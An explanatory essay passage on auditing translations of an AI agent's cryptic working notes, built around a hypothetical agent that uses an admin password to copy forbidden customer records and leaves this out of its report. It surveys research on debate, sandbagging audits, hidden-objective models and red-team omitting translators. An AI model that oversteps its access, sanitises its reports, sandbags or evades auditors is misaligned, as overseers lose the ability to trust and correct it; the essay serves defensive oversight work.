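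*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how well questioning works. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that they couldn't read. In *consultancy*, the judge questioned a single AI adviser that had the story, and the researchers told the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half. In 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong, the cause was that they couldn't extract the key evidence from an adviser arguing for the wrong answer. They often asked for contrary evidence, but they couldn't tell an adviser that had none from one that was hiding it. But AI judges became more accurate with more rounds of questioning, and advisers arguing for the wrong answer became less persuasive.

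The most useful questions have answers the staff can check without reading the shorthand. They could ask the translator to list every note that mentions the customer database, then have a program search the notes for `cdb`. If the program finds 60 notes and the translator listed 45, the staff should ask about the other 15.

### Whether the notes make sense in order

Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, consider how to check a whale-to-English translator when no person understands whales. They propose translating a conversation one turn at a time, shuffling the translated turns, and asking a judge which order reads more naturally. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the original order. A translator that invents fluent text for each turn should score about 0.5, because its inventions won't fit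 together any better in one order than another.

Paradise and colleagues tried the test on human languages for which they could also judge the translations directly. Fifteen OpenAI models translated paragraphs from 100 Wikipedia articles in ten languages with little text online. GPT-5 judged the order by comparing each translation with ten random shufflings. On paragraphs originally written in English, it identified the right order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5. For individual articles, the scores correlated at 0.54 with ratings based on the English versions. When the researchers averaged each translator's scores, the correlation rose to 0.96. The correlation for averaged scores was 0.78 in ten languages that GPT-5 had invented to be very unlike human ones. Like back-translation, the shuffle test is therefore better at ranking translators than at checking one document.

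The test can also give scores that are too low or too high. Even a perfect translator would score near 0.5 on a herd of cows that keep repeating "I'm here. Where are you?", and the same could happen with the agent's notes from long stretches of routine testing. If each turn began with a rising number, a translator that understood only the numbers could get a perfect score, so the staff should remove dates and version numbers before running the test. They also need to translate each note in a separate session, since a translator that sees the neighboring notes can invent a coherent story across them.

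This test is unlikely to catch a careful liar. Suppose the staff divide the notes into 200 groups of ten and an accurate translation scores 0.90. If each of the twenty incriminating notes is in a different group, and sanitizing one lowers its group's score to 0.80, the overall score falls only to 0.89. It may not fall at all, because a sanitized note such as "Test data too thin" still fits naturally before a note about a larger test set. Paradise and colleagues designed the test to detect translators that make things up, and their translator had no reason to hide what a whale said.

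### Whether the translation is any use

A second comment under the essay on o3 suggests a standard benchmark for how well an AI's stated plans predict its actions. The staff can test a translation the same way, using an outside model that needs to know only English. They give this model the log up to a certain point and the translation of the agent's next note, then ask it to choose the agent's next action from four options.

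As in the competence test, the outside model should also make the prediction without the translations. If it correctly predicts 90 of 200 actions from the log alone and 150 with the translations, the translations contain information about what the agent was going to do. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* shows why this comparison is necessary. A monitor that read models' reasoning could tell which answers had changed after a misleading hint, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing.

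A translation that leads to correct predictions may still omit the break-in. The staff can predict the agent's next test run about as well from "Test data too thin. Copied 400 records from the customer database" as from the accurate translation. They should therefore include predictions about later events that depend on the agent's intentions, such as what it leaves out of its report or which files it deletes. The accurate translation ends "Leave this out of the report", so the staff would predict that the report won't mention the 400 records. One such correct prediction is weak evidence that the translation is accurate, because agents also leave out plenty of routine details.

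Another test is to see whether a model can continue the work from the translation. The staff could set up 50 tasks that start partway through the project and give each one to three fresh copies of the agent, one with the original notes, one with the translation and one with neither. If the copies complete 45 tasks with the notes, 38 with the translation and 20 with neither, the translation has preserved (38 − 20)/(45 − 20), or 72%, of the notes' benefit. The staff should repeat the test with an outside model in case the agent's copies can find information in the English wording that people would miss. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* bases its coverage score on a similar idea, but recommends using its measures alongside tests against deliberately evasive models, not in place of them. A translator can keep everything that helps with the work and still drop the admission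 that the database was off limits, since a model doesn't need that admission to complete the tasks.

A translation can be useful even when it is false. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gives an example with two languages. One has a separate word for each of three shapes, while the other can only describe a shape as having few sides or many. A listener who speaks the second language must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of the shape the speaker has in mind. Translating "hexagon" as "many" describes the shape more accurately, but only "few" guarantees that the listener pulls the correct lever. A translator trained to get the correct lever pulled would learn to say "few", and that translation would pass a test that checked only the lever.

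### Finding out what a mark means without asking

Andreas and colleagues instead treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to believe the same things about the speaker's situation. They studied AI agents that had learned to cooperate by sending each other lists of numbers. In one example, the agents were simulated cars that had to cross an intersection without seeing each other. The researchers couldn't ask the agents for a translation, but they could see what each agent sent in a known situation.

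In their notation, a is the speaker's situation, b is what the listener already knows, and z is the message. The belief that z produces is

β(z, b) = p(a | z, b),

the probability of each possible situation given the message and the listener's knowledge. The best translation of a message is the English phrase whose beliefs are closest to these on average. Andreas and colleagues measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

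The staff could use this idea to work out what `!!` means. They put fresh copies of the agent to work in a test environment, with some of its notes as examples of the shorthand. In 50 runs they forbid access to a database, and in another 50 they allow it. Suppose `!!` appears in 30 of the first group and one of the second. If about 10% of the databases in the real project were off limits, the chance that a database marked `!!` is off limits is

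(0.6 × 0.1)/(0.6 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9),

or about 77%. Someone who reads "the database is probably off limits" might put the chance at 80%, for a divergence of about 0.003. Someone who reads "one resource", with no warning, would still put it at 10%, for a divergence of about 1.3. The vaguer translation is clearly worse, and the staff have found this out without a second reader.

Andreas and colleagues also proved a limit on how much translating by belief can harm cooperation. If the divergence is at most D and rewards run from 0 to 1, a listener who always chooses the best action given their beliefs loses at most √(2D) in expected reward, so a D of 0.02 limits the loss to 0.2. But their results in the driving game were modest. They used a simple model of a human listener to predict which of two situations a car had been in. The model agreed with real people 77% of the time. Its predictions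 were right 57% of the time with translations based on belief, 50% with random ones, and 45% with the phrase most likely to occur in the same situations. With messages that people had written, they were right 77% of the time.

The method's main advantage for the staff is that the agent never has to translate anything. To mislead them, it would have to recognize the test environment and change its working notes there, which it may do, since models can often recognize tests. The staff also have to create the situations they want to learn about. Forbidding access to a database is easy, but making an agent want to hide something is harder. They could tell it to leave a detail out of its report and see whether it writes `rpt 0`, though it might use a different mark when it decides on its own to hide something.

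### Having two copies argue

A staff member who questions the agent about its notes is much like the judge in a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer to the same judge. The usual alternative is *debate*, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers and each can point out what the other has omitted.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate and consultancy using people as advisers. Judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read, and the advisers could show them short quotations that the software had verified. When GPT-4 played the advisers, the researchers found no difference between the two. Khan and colleagues later found that debate had a clear advantage with AI advisers. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*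 (2025), people judged the truth of disputed claims with no hidden text.

| Experiment | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human advisers | People | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | 54% | 76% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 60.0% | 70.1% |

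A more capable single adviser can also be more dangerous. Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse with more persuasive consultants but better with more persuasive debaters. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes another experiment where judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In these experiments, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real translator chooses what to report and may be honest far more often, so the accuracy figures measure how well judges cope with a bad adviser and don't predict how often the staff would be wrong.

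The staff could run a debate about a suspicious note by telling one copy of the agent to argue that it records something forbidden and another to argue that it doesn't. But the debate would lack evidence the judge can verify, which Khan and colleagues considered essential. Their judges were less accurate when the arguments came without quotations, and most accurate when they saw only the quotations. Without verified quotations, an adviser can make up a story that supports the wrong answer. A verified quotation of `in:adm` would be little help to staff who can't read it.

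The copies could cite patterns of use instead of quotations. The accusing copy might point to 40 notes containing `!!` and claim that the agent left the marked item alone after 38 of them. The defending copy might reply that `!!` means "busy". The staff can check both claims against the log, which shows what the agent did next and perhaps how heavily others were using the database. They should accept a claim about meaning only if they can test it this way.

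A full debate may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which used code and logic problems, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, judges checked much less when they had a critic. The staff may also do better with people as judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate helped human judges correct their judgments but did not do the same for weaker AI judges. The debaters in that study were played by Claude Opus 4.5, and the judges had all the text that the debaters had.

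Even an accurate judge would make too many mistakes if the staff debated every note. A judge who is right 88% of the time about both harmless and incriminating notes would raise about 238 false alarms among the 2,000 notes and miss two or three of the twenty incriminating ones. It makes more sense to debate only the notes that other tests have flagged and to treat uncertain verdicts as unresolved. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right about 94% of those.

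Two copies of the agent may also share an interest in protecting it, and the accusing copy could deliberately argue badly. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor evidence, so a weak argument would look like an ordinary mistake. The staff could measure this by holding debates about planted confessions and counting how often the accuser makes a convincing case. They also shouldn't ask the copies to work out their differences together, because cooperating copies of a suspect agent could agree on the innocent reading. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) found that cooperation helped the weakest judges more than debate did, by 6.3% on average, although stronger judges did slightly worse with it.

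### A translator that learns what the staff believe

The staff might try to improve the translator by training it on notes whose meaning they already know, then rely on its translations of the rest. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, explains how this could fail.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security cameras will show. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the people watching will think the diamond is safe, though the system's internal state may contain the information that it is gone. The operators therefore train a *reporter*, which answers questions using that internal state. They reward it for correct answers, but they can grade only the cases they understand. The reporter could learn to give the information in the internal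 state, which would make it a direct translator, or to predict what the operators would conclude and say that, which would make it a human simulator. Both answer correctly in every case the operators judge correctly, and they differ only in cases where the operators are wrong.

For the agent's notes, a human simulator would report whatever the staff would infer from the log. The log shows that the agent used the admin password and copied 400 records, and staff who saw nothing else might assume it had permission. The simulator would therefore translate the notes as "Copied 400 records from the customer database to get more test data." Training could even favor a human simulator over an accurate translator. If the staff train the translator on 500 notes and have misunderstood ten of them, an accurate translator will match 490 of their answers, while a human simulator will match all 500. Rewarding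 agreement with the staff could thus produce a human simulator even if it has no goal of protecting anyone.

This is a worst-case argument. The Alignment Research Center didn't claim that training would always produce a human simulator, but it wanted a method that would work even if training did. One possible reply is that an accurate translator may be simpler to learn, because it only has to put what the model already knows into English, while a human simulator also needs a detailed model of how people reason. Trainers could then encourage the translator by penalizing complexity. The Center answers in its report that a very advanced system might think in concepts so unlike ours that translating them would be harder than imitating people. That concern is serious for alien reasoning but less so for a shorthand in which `cdb` stands for "customer database", because a model that can read the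 marks has little left to translate.

The staff could also investigate some notes much more thoroughly than the rest, for example by checking access rules and recovering deleted files, and leave those notes out of the training data. A translator that repeats what staff would infer from the log should fail on the notes where the investigation showed that inference to be wrong. But if the staff then train on those notes too, the translator could learn to predict what they would believe after a thorough investigation. It would still be unreliable about anything no investigation could uncover.

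Another reply is to reward the reporter when a separate AI system finds its answers useful. The report's objection is that the reporter could hide the useful information in its choice of words while giving people the answers they expect. The same problem would arise if the staff rewarded a translator for helping a copy of the agent continue its work.

The self-report training described earlier made models more willing to admit hidden objectives, which gives some reason to expect honesty to extend beyond the training cases. But the researchers knew what those objectives were, whereas the staff need the translator to be honest about things in the agent's notes that they don't know.

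### Learning the shorthand from the notes alone

An outside model that failed the competence test might still learn the shorthand by studying the notes, but it would have no *parallel text*, meaning passages it could see in both shorthand and English. *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022) analyzes when translation is possible without parallel text. In the paper's simplified languages, errors fall as the language becomes more complex and as the speakers of the two languages have more in common to talk about.

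The complexity of the notes helps because it makes a wrong glossary easier to expose. Many different glossaries will turn a few repetitive marks into sensible English, but if the notes describe hundreds of connected events, a wrong meaning for `cdb` will turn some of those events into nonsense. The agent's notes should also share a lot with English documents, because the project's manuals and bug reports describe the same databases and tests. A learner can also use the log.

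A theorem by Paradise and colleagues helps to show how much text this might take. Suppose a learner chooses among N possible translators by testing each one on m independent samples, using an error score between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of the translator it chooses exceeds the lowest possible error among the N by no more than

√(2 ln(N/δ)/m).

If the shorthand has 300 abbreviations with ten possible meanings each, N is 10^300. With 2,000 notes and δ at 0.05, the limit is about 0.83, which guarantees almost nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 139,000 notes. If the staff can work out all but 50 of the abbreviations from the log, and those 50 have four possible meanings each, the limit for 2,000 notes is about 0.27. These limits cover the worst case, so real learning may go much better. The figures are also only a rough guide because the notes aren't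 independent samples. Still, they suggest the staff should work out as many abbreviations as they can from the log before asking a model to guess the rest.

Paradise and colleagues also argue that observing animals can be nearly as good as experimenting on them while translators are still crude. In their example, an observation costs 1/2,400 as much as an experiment, and an observer who spends a quarter of the experimenter's budget ends up with an error at most about 0.05 higher. The staff can do both, because running the agent in a test environment costs far less than playing recordings to whales. Experiments could clarify the marks that the existing notes leave ambiguous.

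The error score measures only how well the translations fit the evidence it uses. If it rewards ordinary-sounding English and agreement with the log, the learner may favor an innocent reading of `!!`, for much the same reason that Schulz's reward could favor one. But an outside model has less incentive than the agent to slant its mistakes. The staff should still avoid starting from a model in the agent's family, because of the risk of subliminal learning.

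The learned translator can be useful without mastering the whole shorthand. If it learns 200 of the 300 abbreviations and passes the competence test on notes that use only those, the staff can compare its independent translations of those notes with the agent's and look for patterns in the differences.

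## Testing the checks against translators trained to omit

If the staff run every check they can on the finished translation and find nothing wrong, either the translation is accurate or the checks are too weak to show that it isn't. To judge which is more likely, the staff need to know how the same checks perform on a translator that leaves things out.

Suppose the staff think there is a one in five chance that their translator hides serious content. If their checks flag 90% of the translators that do this and 10% of honest ones, a clean result lowers the chance from 20% to about 3%. If the checks flag only 30% of the dishonest ones, a clean result lowers it only to about 16%. The only way to find out the real rates is to build translators that omit things and see how often auditors catch them.

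### An omitting translator and its honest twin

A red team, which plays the opponent, prepares the translators. An audit team runs the checks on them without knowing which are dishonest. A referee who belongs to neither team keeps the answer key.

The red team trains one translator to omit a single class of content, such as any statement that the author used access it had no permission to use. The definition of this class should be precise enough that two people would agree on which statements it covers. The red team also trains an *honest twin* from the same starting model, on the same notes and for the same length of time, but with complete translations. Any extra training changes a model, so a check that merely detected extra training would catch the dishonest translator every time. It would also flag the twin, and the auditors would see that it was useless.

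The referee needs test notes that neither translator saw in training, and must know what each statement in them means. The agent's shorthand is a poor choice because the staff don't know what most of its notes mean. The red team could instead write project notes in English and put them into an invented code, but the results would apply to the agent's notes only to the extent that the code resembles the agent's shorthand.

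The referee should also confirm that the dishonest translator omits the chosen content and that its twin doesn't. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released a collection of models with hidden habits for researchers to practice auditing on. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) screened 13 of the smaller models. Only seven showed their supposed habit in more than half of the situations meant to bring it out and clearly more often than the original model did, so an auditor who found nothing in the other six might have been right.

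The full test requires access to a model's weights or to a service that trains models for customers. Staff who have neither can delete statements by hand from accurate translations and run their checks on the results, as in the test of the back-translator. This won't tell them how well follow-up questions work, because they have no translator trained to omit that could answer them.

### Detection, false alarms and recovered content

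A check's *detection rate* is the share of altered translations that it flags, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of accurate translations that it flags. The *share of omitted content recovered* is how much of the missing material the staff end up knowing. A check that shows that something is missing, but not what, can have a high detection rate and still recover little of the omitted content.

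Suppose the test uses 1,000 notes. The dishonest translator drops a statement from 100 of them, and the honest twin translates all 1,000 accurately. The auditors try two checks, back-translation with a count of segments and comparison with an outside model's translation. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| When the auditors flag a note | Altered notes flagged, of 100 | Twin's accurate notes flagged, of 1,000 | Missing statements recovered, of 100 |
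|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation shows a gap | 60 | 80 | 10 |
| The outside translation differs | 50 | 50 | 45 |
| Either of these | 75 | 118 | 51 |
| Both of these | 35 | 12 | 33 |

Back-translation detects more omissions, but the omitted content appears in a notation the auditors can't read, so they recover little beyond a few numbers and file names. The outside model usually supplies the missing statement in English. Using both checks and acting when either detects an omission raises the detection rate to 75%. It would be 80% if the checks missed notes independently.

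Of the staff's 2,000 notes, at least one check would flag 15 of the 20 incriminating ones and about 234 accurate ones. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take about 21 hours. Reviewing only the notes that both checks flag would take less than three hours, but would cover only 7 of the 20 incriminating ones. Staff looking for a break-in should probably accept the longer review.

*OmitEHR* (2026), which looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries, makes the same trade-off adjustable. A larger review budget catches more omissions but gives people more to read. The method also separates whether a sentence belongs in the summary from whether the summary contains it, and it learns what belongs from clinicians' past summaries. The staff have no past summaries of agents' notes to learn from, so to test a summarizer they have to use the red team's definition of the omitted class to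 decide what belongs.

The detection rate may also be lower in real use than in the test. The dishonest translator in this example altered one note in ten, while the staff are looking for alterations in one in a hundred, and Fu and colleagues found that models are worse at noticing omissions when there are fewer of them. The red team should therefore include translators that rarely omit anything.

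A thousand notes from one pair of translators don't show how often auditors would catch dishonest translators in general. If auditors caught five out of five, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55%. They would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at least 90%. They would also have to test 29 honest counterparts without a false alarm to show, with the same confidence, that they wrongly accuse no more than about 10%.

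### Audits of models with hidden habits

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a translator or summarizer to hide things from an overseer and then measures whether the overseer's checks catch it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2021) came closest in *Spinning Language Models*. They trained summarizers and translators to slant texts that mention a chosen name, and tested a detection method on three of the models.

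In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) tested an omission check on 80 matched pairs of summaries, though without a dishonest model. In each pair, one summary included a particular fact and the other left it out. The check replaces the fact in the source with others of the same type and measures how much the probability a language model assigns to the unchanged summary shifts. The shift should be larger for a summary that contains the fact. The staff could try this by changing `cp 400` to `cp 700`, but only with a model that can read the shorthand. Karkehabadi and colleagues also warn that the score depends on wording, so it isn't the probability that the summary covers the fact.

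The rest of the evidence comes from audits of models with other hidden habits. In 2025, Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave four teams a model they had trained to pursue a hidden objective, exploiting flaws in how its answers were scored. Three of the teams found the objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. The teams weren't also given models without a hidden objective, so the result doesn't provide a false-alarm rate.

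To make such tests repeatable, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 habits, such as flattery or inventing citations, and then trained it not to admit to the habit. They combined two ways of teaching each habit with two ways of discouraging confessions, which produced 56 models. The auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its habit. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

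The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only hold conversations with the model. The best additional tool, which had the model continue a wide variety of texts outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%. But success depended heavily on how the models had learned their habits. Averaged across tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group, which had learned from documents describing the habit, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. A team that practiced only on the easiest group would therefore greatly overestimate its own skill. For the hardest group, nine of the 12 additional tools made the auditor do worse.

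Two of the habits resemble those of a bad translator. Some models withheld information from users who might harm animals, and the auditor identified this habit in 60 of 64 runs through conversation alone. Others gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. The auditor rarely discovered this habit until it had a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation, because the model then wrote users who claimed to work at Anthropic. A translator that softened its text only for a company's safety team would be similarly hard to catch unless the auditors varied who appeared to be asking.

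Good evidence didn't always help the auditor. When it could read summaries of conversations that another program had held with the models, it relied on them too much, asked far fewer questions of its own, and identified the animal habit in only 37 of 64 runs. Summaries of one model's conversations described its growing enthusiasm directly, but the auditor mistook this for a tendency to agree with users. A check that works well by itself may therefore add nothing to the final decision, so the staff should test their whole procedure, including the people who read the flags and decide what they mean.

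### Honest models that look dishonest

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors some models that *sandbagged*, meaning they did worse on certain tests than they could, and some that didn't. The red team prepared five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, two that sandbagged and three that performed normally. It could give any of the five a harmless oddity, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives. To win, the auditors had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and 50% or less for each normal one, and support every accusation with clear evidence.

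After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three innocent models, largely because the oddities made the innocent models' answers look suspicious. If the test had included only the guilty models, it would have shown a detection rate of one in two without revealing the false alarms. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors classified two correctly. Taylor and colleagues caution that one audit team and so few models can't provide reliable rates.

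Honest translators will have oddities too, though unlike the red team's decoys, these aren't meant to mislead. One translator may make mistakes with numbers, and another may tone down every insult. Some of the honest twins in a test should have faults like these, to test whether the audit team can tell a poor translator from a dishonest one.

The audit also suggested a way to fix a sandbagging model without first proving that it was sandbagging. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance on that test. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. Staff might likewise get a better translation by training their translator on a few accurate examples, whether or not it had been hiding anything. This could fail because the audit's sandbaggers had been trained to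 perform fully when given a password, which may have made them easier to fix than a model that sandbags for its own reasons. A translator trained on notes that the staff understand may also learn to tell them what they already believe.

### A model that leaves out risks

Kane and colleagues trained five pairs of small models, one of which is the closest published match to an omitting translator and its honest counterpart. In one example, a user who hasn't exercised for 12 years has entered a marathon next month and asks whether to book a hotel near the start. The honest model warns about injury and recommends withdrawing from the race. The other model recommends the hotel and wishes the user luck. It leaves out the risk only when its instructions indicate that nobody reviews its replies.

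Kane and colleagues tried ten ways of getting the models to reveal their habits, such as starting a confession and letting the model finish it, and ran each one 100 times per model. The honest models produced apparent confessions about as often as the others, so an auditor without the honest twins for comparison might have taken these confessions as proof of guilt.

Training both models in a pair on blatant examples of the habit did work when only a small share of their weights, typically 3–10%, was adjusted. In all five pairs, the model that already had the habit then showed it more strongly than its twin. When too many weights were adjusted, both models learned the habit and the difference disappeared. The method also distinguished the seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B, but the original was not an honest twin, so some of that difference could come from the extra training.

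An auditor who uses this method must already suspect a particular habit and have examples of it. Kane and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They also didn't test the approach the staff would find most natural, comparing a model's output with a source that contains a known risk. That comparison should expose the omission directly, but only when the model has no sign that anyone will review its work.

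### Omissions that researchers did not create

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) argue in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* that models trained by researchers to conceal things may be poor stand-ins for models that conceal things in ordinary use. They studied Chinese models whose developers trained them to conceal things, though not for an experiment. These models often refuse to discuss subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or say false things about them, but occasionally answer correctly.

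The researchers used an uncensored model to collect more than 1,500 facts relevant to 90 questions, then measured what share of these facts the censored models gave. Over ten answers to each question, one small Qwen model gave 26% of the facts. After the researchers trained it on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored subjects, it gave 73%. None of the methods they tried eliminated false answers.

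They also asked the models to judge their own answers. When they presented an answer as another model's work, the censored model judged it nearly as well as an uncensored model did. When they instead asked the small Qwen model whether its last response contained anything inaccurate, it answered yes more often after truthful answers than after untruthful ones. This is another reason for the staff to have translations checked in a new session, without telling the checker that a copy of itself wrote them.

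These models were answering from memory, whereas a translator has its source in front of it. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) comes closer to translation by comparing DeepSeek's answers with its visible reasoning, which serves as the source text. Only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics led to an error message or an empty reply. But answers on other topics left out or diluted material from the reasoning, especially when the prompt mentioned the Chinese government or contained language meant to mobilize people.

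*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes models that replaced or removed parts of a text even when asked to reproduce it, sometimes while appearing to comply in full. GPT-5 returned versions with the problematic sections removed more often than the other models did. One model refused to repeat a Wikipedia page that named people accused of sexual harassment and offered a "neutral overview" instead.

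The staff could turn this into a simple test by giving the translator English passages, including some confessions of break-ins, and asking for exact copies. An ordinary file-comparison program would find every missing word, so the result wouldn't depend on anyone's judgment. A translator that drops a confession from an English copy shouldn't be trusted with shorthand. Passing the test wouldn't show that a translator is faithful when translating, because omissions are easier to detect in a copy than in a translation.

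### How far trained omission resembles the real thing

A translator that the red team has trained to omit one class of content may be unusually easy to catch. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 test models that researchers had trained on narrow subjects, such as false facts about baking. Comparing a model's internal states before and after this training revealed the subject, even when the model was processing unrelated web pages. An AI auditor with access to these comparisons was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as auditors that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying the details. Auditors who relied on such traces could do very well in a test but find nothing in a translator that had become too tactful during ordinary training.

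Mixing unrelated text into the training removed most of the traces, although some models then learned the intended behavior less well. The red team can mix in unrelated text when training both the dishonest translator and its twin, then recheck that the dishonest one still omits what it was trained to omit.

Trained omission can also be harder to catch than omission a translator chooses itself. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained directly to sandbag doesn't need to reason about it, so its chain of thought doesn't reveal the sandbagging. A translator that decided for itself to hide a break-in might write down why. Since trained omission could be either easier or harder to catch, the staff can't treat the detection rate from a test as a minimum or a maximum for real use.

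After a few rounds, auditors may also learn the red team's habits. They might notice, for instance, that its dishonest translators always write slightly shorter entries, and do well for a reason unrelated to the staff's translator. They should therefore adjust their checks on one set of translators and report results only for another, as Casademunt and colleagues did when they tuned their methods on ten questions and reported results for the other 90. Ideally, different people would prepare the second set from a different base model and choose a different class of content to omit. If the auditors catch nine out of ten translators that hide break-ins but only three out of ten that hide deleted backups, they have probably learned to look for break-ins.

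## Deciding how far to rely on a rendering

The staff now have a translation of all 2,000 passages, the results of several checks, and some idea of how often those checks catch a dishonest translator. They still have to decide what actions the translation justifies, which depends partly on whether it contains a confession.

### Admissions and reassurances

A copy of the agent has no obvious reason to make up a translation like "I got in with the admin password". If it instead translates the same note as a description of a routine test, the staff learn much less, because a dishonest translator would write that too.

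Suppose a sanitizing translator hides 90% of break-ins, an honest one misses 5%, and both report a break-in for 1% of harmless notes. The table shows how many times more likely each result is when it is true than when it is false.

| | Honest translator | Sanitizing translator |
|---|---|---|
| The translation reports a break-in | 95 | 10 |
| The translation reports nothing unusual | 20 | 1.1 |

An admission is therefore useful evidence whichever kind of translator the staff have. A reassurance from a sanitizing translator is almost worthless.

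Admissions still need checking. An honest translator with these error rates would report 19 of the 20 incriminating notes, but it would also report break-ins in about 20 of the 1,980 harmless ones, so about half of its admissions would be wrong. Models can also falsely confess, as Kane and colleagues found with their honest models. An admission in an ordinary translation deserves more weight than one that follows a leading question such as "Doesn't this note describe a break-in?"

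An admission also earns extra credibility only if the translator has something to lose by making it. An outside model that knows nothing about the agent loses nothing by reporting a break-in, so the staff should judge its report by the model's competence. A translator with a stake might admit a small breach so that the staff are less likely to suspect it of hiding a larger one, so one confession doesn't show that the rest of the translation is complete.

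If the model admits to an action, the staff can usually check that quickly against the log, but they may have no way to check what it says to reassure them about its motives.

### What a passed check is worth

Say the staff put the chance that their translator sanitizes at 10% before running any checks. Their tests suggest that 30% of sanitizing translators and 95% of honest ones would pass. If theirs passes, the chance that it sanitizes is

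(0.10 × 0.30)/(0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.03/0.885,

or about 3.4%. In other words, out of 1,000 such translators, 30 sanitizing ones and 855 honest ones would pass.

The 30% may not apply to the staff's translator, because it comes from translators that a red team built. If those dropped whole sentences and the staff's translator softens them instead, the staff's translator might have an 80% chance of passing despite being dishonest. A pass would then lower the estimated chance of dishonesty only from 10% to 8.6%. The starting estimate matters too, and it may need to be higher for a copy of the agent than for an outside model.

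| Sanitizing translators that pass | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.4% | 12% | 24% |
| 60% | 6.6% | 21% | 39% |
| 80% | 8.6% | 27% | 46% |
| 95% | 10% | 30% | 50% |

In the bottom row the checks can't tell the two kinds of translator apart, so a pass changes nothing.

If the staff can't decide whether the test translators were realistic, they should average the pass rates. If 30% and 80% are equally likely, the average is 55%, and a pass leaves a 6% chance that the translator sanitizes. They should also consider how few translators they tested. If the 30% means that three out of ten passed, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, which would put the chance that a translator sanitizes after passing between 0.8% and 7%.

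A second check helps only to the extent that it catches sanitizing translators that passed the first. If the second check had the same pass rates as the first and were independent of it, it would lower the 3.4% to 1.1%. But if 80% of the sanitizing translators that passed the first check also pass the second, the figure falls only to 2.9%. The staff can measure this overlap by running both checks on the same test translators.

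The staff should be especially careful about counting two AI reviewers as two checks. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) describes a benchmark built from pairs of values in 40 subject areas, with one value belonging in a record and the other foreign to it. The researchers meant it to be impossible to tell which was which from a single record, and two frontier models independently approved all 40 pairs. A simple count then showed that the foreign value was the larger, higher-ranking or later one in 25 of the 28 pairs that could be compared, so a model could beat chance without understanding the record. After the researchers repaired the benchmark, three of their own findings turned out to be wrong, including a 90% success rate that fell to 68.2%. The staff may learn more by counting segments or searching the log than by adding another model's opinion.

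### What an unchecked translation can support

A mistake costs more in some decisions than in others, so the staff don't need equally strong evidence for all of them.

| Decision | Can an unchecked translation support it? | What else the staff need |
|---|---|---|
| Triage, or choosing which notes to examine first | Yes | A random sample of the notes that look harmless |
| Opening an investigation | Yes, if it contains an admission | Nothing more to begin, but confirmation before blaming anyone |
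| Clearing an incident | No | Checks that the translator has passed, and evidence that doesn't come from the translator |
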